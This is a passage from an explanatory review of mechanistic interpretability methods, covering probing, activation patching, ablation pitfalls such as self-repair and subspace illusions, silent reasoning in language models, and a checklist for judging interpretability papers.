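where both expectations use the probabilities that the probes give to each possible state. If the best move is worth 2.0 by this calculation and the agent makes one worth 1.4, the gap is 0.6.

Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, although the probes located the agent less precisely afterwards. Okcu and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning helps the agent act on what it already represents, rather than giving it a clearer picture of the grid. The evidence is limited because the fitted values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions. A gap may therefore mean that the agent failed to act on its beliefs, or that the researchers misjudged what it valued.

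Two other findings don't depend on those values. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. In the decisions where they had also asked about the grid, the preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with any answer about the grid changing from right to wrong or the reverse.

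Okcu and colleagues then intervened on the reasoning text and on hidden states. When they gave the model one grid and part of its reasoning about another decision, it usually gave a higher probability to the move that matched the reasoning. That move had a probability between 0.60 and 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the model had originally chosen on the grid it was given. They also added a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The table compares this with changes to the hidden states at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning.

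| Change | How often it worked |
|---|---|
| Added sentence, model less than 70% sure of its move | 100% |
| Added sentence, model at least 95% sure | 62.5% |
| Neutral sentence (any change of move) | 9.6% |
| Hidden states pushed towards a chosen move | 3.6% |
| Hidden states pushed in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Hidden states replaced with those from another decision | 20.8% |

The text clearly influences the choice, but the comparison between the added sentence and the hidden-state edits is uneven. The sentence identifies a move as correct, so the model may follow it like an instruction, and every layer processes it. The hidden-state edits affected a short stretch of text, and the model could still attend to all of its earlier reasoning, which supported the original move.

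The hidden-state test also did not target the beliefs that the probes had read. Okcu and colleagues chose this location because they could decode how settled the model's choice was there, rather than which way it would go. They did not change the model's representation of its position or of the door and check whether it moved accordingly. Others did run this kind of test on the planned pushes of the Sokoban agents. The study shows that information can be easy to decode while some edits nearby have little effect. Okcu and colleagues warn that this does not show that the model leaves the information unused.

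### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Text edits also can't reveal reasoning that never appears in the text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clear example when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a next line ending in "rabbit".

The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance, rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. They extracted these features with a simpler network trained to imitate the model's layers, a method similar to the one used to analyse the chess network BT4.

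To test whether these features were a plan, the researchers suppressed the one for "rabbit" at the line break. The model then wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", although this doesn't rhyme. The earlier words of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending, so the edit affected more than the choice of the last word. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

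This meets the third condition of the working test, because inserting a different plan made the model follow it. It is also look-ahead, since the model chose the current word based on a later one. However, the plan covers only one line of verse, and the sample is small.

The experiment shows little about the role of attention. Attention heads must carry the plan from the line break to the words in the second line, but the method takes the attention weights from the original run as given and doesn't explain them. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published examples don't fairly represent how well it works.

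Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for silent reasoning more generally. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the words that a model is ready to output at some point in its processing, whether or not it goes on to output them. It uses a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input, to measure how an activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. The logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues used on the chess network, skips the later layers, whereas the Jacobian lens accounts for their average effect.

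Gurnee and colleagues call the representations found in this way the J-space. They report that the model can describe what is in the J-space, hold something there when asked, and use the J-space for intermediate reasoning steps that it does not write down. In an example from Anthropic, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

Anthropic reports that patterns in Claude's J-space causally affect its performance on complex tasks, although they are smaller than other representations in the model. When the researchers kept Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. Speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar mostly do not involve the J-space. The size of an activation is therefore a poor guide to its importance, as is the size of an attention weight.

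However, if blocking an entire class of representations removes complex abilities, this shows that something in the J-space is necessary for them, but not which steps the model took on a particular question. Because the lens averages over many contexts, it may also give the wrong reading for an activation that has an unusual effect in the present one. It is designed to detect contents that correspond to words, so it could miss reasoning in some other form. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence so far comes from the company that built the models.

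### From single models to full agents

van Duijn and colleagues define an agent built on a language model as the model together with its harness, the program that calls it repeatedly, runs its tools and decides what text it sees next. Their textbook has a chapter on mechanistic interpretability for such agents. The methods it covers, such as the logit lens, activation patching and the extraction of features, all apply to a single network.

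There is still very little mechanistic evidence about agents that work through dozens of tool calls. The rhyming experiment concerned one line of text. The grid-world agent chose a series of moves, but it saw the whole grid each time and had no record of its earlier steps. The search agents had a long history, but the researchers measured their attention and behaviour without changing any hidden states.

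A full agent keeps much of its working state outside the network, in its notes, search results and files, which is one reason it is hard to test what the agent is reasoning about. Suppose researchers found the activations that encode an agent's belief that a document dates from 1898, and changed them to encode 1889. The agent might base its next search on 1889, but on the following step the model would read the original document again and could revert to 1898. Researchers would therefore have to maintain the change over many steps, or change the text and the activations together, and then follow the agent's actions to the end of the task.

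## When can an intervention mislead?

An intervention shows how an altered network behaves, but researchers usually want to know how the unaltered network works. To infer this, they assume that they changed only what they meant to change and that the rest of the network worked as usual. Either assumption can fail, and even when both hold, the result may fit several accounts of what the network was computing.

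### Self-repair

Suppose head A adds 4 to the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Head B, in a later layer, adds 4 minus whatever A added.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | – | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | – | 4 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 |

If attention head A produces the answer in the intact model, and head B produces it only when A is removed, someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. But the model can't produce the answer when both are removed.

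McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers compensated for an ablated attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual sentences. They compared the layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the answer's logit itself, with its total effect, which is how far the logit falls when the layer's output is replaced. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation it should be at least as large, since an ablation can also damage later layers.

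After the ablation, a later attention layer added more to the answer than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally push the leading answer down, did so less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues' model showed this self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes self-repair.

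Part of the effect needs no other head at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new number S′ amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the result for a head in the last layer with nothing else after it:

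change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.51, but the amplification raises it by 0.30, so it falls by only 0.21. An ablation would then measure less than half of the head's real contribution.

Rushing and Nanda attributed possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. They also found that self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the prediction improved without the head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

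Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. In the invented example, nothing switches on when A disappears, because B follows the same rule throughout. They propose that real components behave similarly, each contributing

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

where λ is the strength of the signal from an important earlier component, own is what the later component contributes without that signal, and γ is fixed. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite answer. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the later component lowers the right answer's score by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 once the signal is gone. This looks like a repair, but it is the release of a standing opposition.

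They tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later components, mostly single neurons, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the indirect-object task followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

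This is good evidence that much self-repair is a fixed response. The rule may not cover all self-repair, because the researchers chose components that write words for "true" or "false", and the straight line holds only within the natural range of the signal. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, they found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation, and that the reversal weakens when the previous layer writes less. But they did not find this in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first described backup heads.

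On either explanation, removing components one at a time underestimates their importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main heads changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest.

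Their remedy is to measure every other head twice:

score = (effect of ablating the head after removing the main heads) − (effect in the intact model)

In the invented example, B scores 4 − 0 = 4, while a head that does nothing scores 0. On the real model, this score ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

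Gong and colleagues tested whether any severe damage would have exposed the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in depth and in how much harm removing them caused. When they removed these sets instead, the method ranked the backups no better than chance. The remedy still requires researchers to know the main heads already, and even then some of the candidates it lists are false.

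### Ablations of different strength

Zeroing a component's output can put the network in a state it never meets, but how unusual that state is varies from component to component. λ makes this measurable. If an activation is a on the original input and a′ on an input with the opposite answer, then replacing it with v gives

λ = (v − m) / ((a − a′) / 2)

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, so m is 4. Replacing 6 with zero gives λ = −2, twice as far from the midpoint as the value for the false statement. If the neuron's average over a dataset is 3, mean ablation gives −0.5. Resampling from another input with an activation of 5 gives 0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. A paper could describe all three as removing the neuron.

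Zeroing also affects the rescaling described above. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small model and looked at the tokens where that head mattered most. The rest of the stream was amplified on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been supporting that answer.

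Researchers who use zeroing to find a circuit may include too many components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing was too aggressive, and that the reduced model needed more components to keep performing well. Some of those extra components may be there only to prevent the disturbance that zeroing causes.

Mean ablation and resampling usually stay closer to normal activations, but they preserve whatever the reference inputs have in common. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces activations with a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. This limits the damage caused merely by inserting an unusual value, although no replacement is neutral in every respect.

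### The corrupted input and the metric

*How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that patching can only find parts of the computation that differ between the two inputs. If the next word should be a name in both inputs, patching will miss the components that make the model predict a name.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe an engineered transformer whose correct circuit is known. It reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit if it is tested by zeroing, which destroys the positions, but not if it is tested by resampling, which changes nothing. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model and another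 like it, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit as to search for it.

They also retested the circuit from the indirect-object study, which had reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference. Scores fell when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated heads at every word instead of only at the words where the circuit didn't need them. When they ablated connections between heads rather than whole heads, typical scores rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name by a larger margin than the full model did. These high scores are worrying because this version comes closest to the hypothesis Wang and colleagues proposed. Some other combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

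The order of averaging also affects the score. If the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, averaging the logit differences first gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. In the real data, scores varied widely between sentences, so the original 87% described the average well but many individual sentences badly.

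The factual-recall results in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* showed that the choice of output measure matters too. Measuring probability, for example, can hide an effect. Suppose a corrupted input has already reduced an answer's probability to 0.01, and patching in a head that opposes the answer reduces it to 0.001. The probability has fallen by only 0.009, but the log odds have fallen by 2.3.

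The choice of ablation should depend on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues recommend zeroing if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model produces. They also ask researchers to specify the task and to report the worst cases as well as the average.

### Patching a single direction

Researchers often change an activation along one direction that seems to carry a particular piece of information, instead of replacing the entire activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that such a change can activate a pathway the model does not normally use.

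Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but if it changed, later layers would add four times its value to the logit difference in favour of "Mary". The activation is therefore (1, 0) for "Mary" and (−1, 0) for "John".

Now patch John's activation into Mary's run along the direction (1, 1) only. Mary's activation has a component of (0.5, 0.5) in that direction, and John's has (−0.5, −0.5). Swapping them gives

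(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The second entry is now −1, so the logit difference moves by 4 towards "John". The direction therefore seems to encode the name and control the answer. But patching the whole activation gives (−1, 0), which leaves the logit difference unchanged.

A quick check is whether patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the entire activation. If it does, patching that direction may have opened a dormant route. Makelov and colleagues also split such a direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't. In the example, the part that affects later layers is (0, 1). Both inputs have the value 0 along (0, 1), so patching along it has no effect.

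In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, so the test could reject good explanations. They also argue that the cases found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a good reason not to treat a failed test as final, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. The check is most needed when researchers found a direction by searching for a large effect. The main chess experiments avoid the problem because they replaced whole activations. The Sokoban experiments added chosen vectors to the agent's memory, which could in principle have activated an unused route.

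### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Deleting parts of a network can mislead researchers if the network computes the same answer in two ways. Suppose a network must answer "yes" if exactly one of two conditions holds. One pair of units computes "at least one holds" and "both hold", and the network subtracts the second result from the first. Another pair computes "only the first holds" and "only the second holds", and the network adds the results. It answers "yes" if either calculation gives 1. If researchers delete one pair, the other still gives the right answer for all four possible inputs, so they would have found a small circuit with a perfect score. Another team could delete the other pair, find a different circuit with the same score and describe a different algorithm.

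In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched for competing explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they looked for a proposed algorithm in the activations, more than one algorithm fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in several places. This goes beyond the earlier point that different attention weights can give the same output, because these explanations also passed causal tests.

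Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, language models with random parameters, which cannot do the indirect-object task, scored 100% on a causal test of whether they used an algorithm for it. The translation itself had computed the answers, much as a powerful probe can compute an answer that the model doesn't represent.

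Allowing only simple translations, usually linear ones, makes a match more informative, but it assumes that the network stores its variables in a simple form. Running the same search on a random network is a good control, which Jenner and colleagues used for their chess probe. An intervention can sometimes distinguish between rival circuits if they would respond to it differently. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. For someone who only wants to predict or control the network, any explanation that reliably allows this may be good enough. Having several explanations that fit is a bigger problem for a claim about what an agent was reasoning about.

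### Recovery within a working model

If a patch restores a behaviour, it doesn't follow that the patched heads produce it by themselves. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) explain why in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, sequences of 200 symbols, of which either 50 or 150 were Bs and the rest Cs. They measured how the number of Bs affected the model's preference between two unrelated words, "various" and "successful".

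For sequences with all the Bs first, ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect. Replacing that head's output with its average from the other kind of sequence reproduced the effect almost exactly, with a score of 0.97 out of 1. These results don't show that the head is sufficient alone, because the model's other 383 heads and all its feed-forward layers were still running. Some of them may have supplied information that the head needed, or turned its output into an answer. To show that a set of heads is sufficient alone, researchers would have to ablate the rest, as Wang and colleagues did.

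The study gives stronger evidence for the weaker claim that the selected heads influence the answer. Ablating the sets of heads chosen with 50 and 150 Bs also removed 61% to 84% of the effect when the model compared other numbers. The researchers then chose eight heads using symbols and the answers "yes" and "no", and tested them on a task in ordinary English. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open", and judged which of two states had more support. Ablating the eight heads lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, from 77.2% to 69.0%. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating heads chosen on the English task itself lowered it by 15.2 points.

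### From an effect to a label

These eight heads may be where the model weighs evidence, or they may instead help it write "yes" or "no", which both tasks required. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their results.

Some of their other measurements suggest that the answer words matter. Ablating heads chosen with "various" and "successful" as the answer words removed 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". A head that only tallied the symbols should depend less on which words express the result.

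The researchers also tested separately where the heads attend and what they copy. In three of the four orderings of the symbols, changing only what a representative head copied reproduced 85% to 92% of the effect, while changing only its attention weights reproduced 12% to 35%. So the heads mostly received different information from the same places, and earlier components had probably done some of the counting. Comparing attention maps would have missed most of the effect.

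A component can also be important because it strengthens a signal that others produced. Suppose a component doubles any logit difference that reaches it, in this case from 2 to 4. Ablating it halves the difference, but the component would do the same doubling for any question and encodes nothing specific to this one. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such components from the sources of an ability by copying the trained parameters of single components from a model that follows instructions into the model it was trained from. If a component's own parameters help to restore the ability, it is a candidate source. The candidates were mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered and passed on their signals. The method needs two versions of the same model and can locate only what training changed between them.

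Labels such as "planning" or "belief" imply more than an effect on one output. If a component represents Maxi's belief about his chocolate, editing it should change both the model's answer about where he will look and its prediction of whether an empty blue cupboard would surprise him. The edit should not change the model's answer about where the chocolate really is. A component that only makes the model output the word "blue" would fail this test. For "planning", the Sokoban and rhyming experiments came closest to such a test by inserting a different plan.

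### A benchmark for localisation methods

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025), compares methods for finding the parts of a model that matter. Half of the benchmark scores circuits of different sizes by how well they reproduce the full model's behaviour. The best methods either estimated each component's effect from gradients or trained a set of switches to keep only the useful components.

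The other half tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable. Researchers change the variable there and check whether the output changes as it should. Methods trained with labelled examples of the variable did best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to split activations into features without such labels, did no better than the individual entries of the activation vector.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes how other teams then competed on the benchmark. Teams located circuits better when they combined several methods and discarded components whose effects were unstable. More flexible, nonlinear methods substantially improved the results for variables. Sutter and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about this improvement, because a more flexible method can score higher by doing more of the computation itself.

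The benchmark shows that some methods are better than others at a defined task, but its scores depend on the kind of ablation it uses.

### What to check in a paper

A reader without access to the model can still look for five things:

- Matched controls. A random head is a weak control if the chosen heads are all in late layers or cause much more damage. A good control matches the number of components, their depth and, where possible, the size of the disturbance. For a trained probe or translation, it should include a random network.

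- Held-out inputs. If researchers choose the most effective heads from hundreds, some will look good by chance. They should fix the choice, then test it on new examples, preferably with different wording. In the English task, Li and colleagues used new pairs of states and newly written reports.

- More than one kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments, which used zeroing, with mean ablation. Li and colleagues tried eight replacements, and for one ordering of the symbols the share of the effect removed fell to 52%.

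- Effect sizes in units that mean something. The single head that removed 91% of an effect sounds decisive, but the whole effect was a shift of 0.24 in log odds, enough to move a preference from 50% to 56%. In another ordering it was 3.2, which would move 50% to 96%. A percentage of an effect should come with the effect itself, and with its spread across examples.

- Rival hypotheses. The paper should name at least one other account that would explain the main result, such as general damage, a backup component or a head that only writes the answer. It should then report an experiment in which that account predicts something different.
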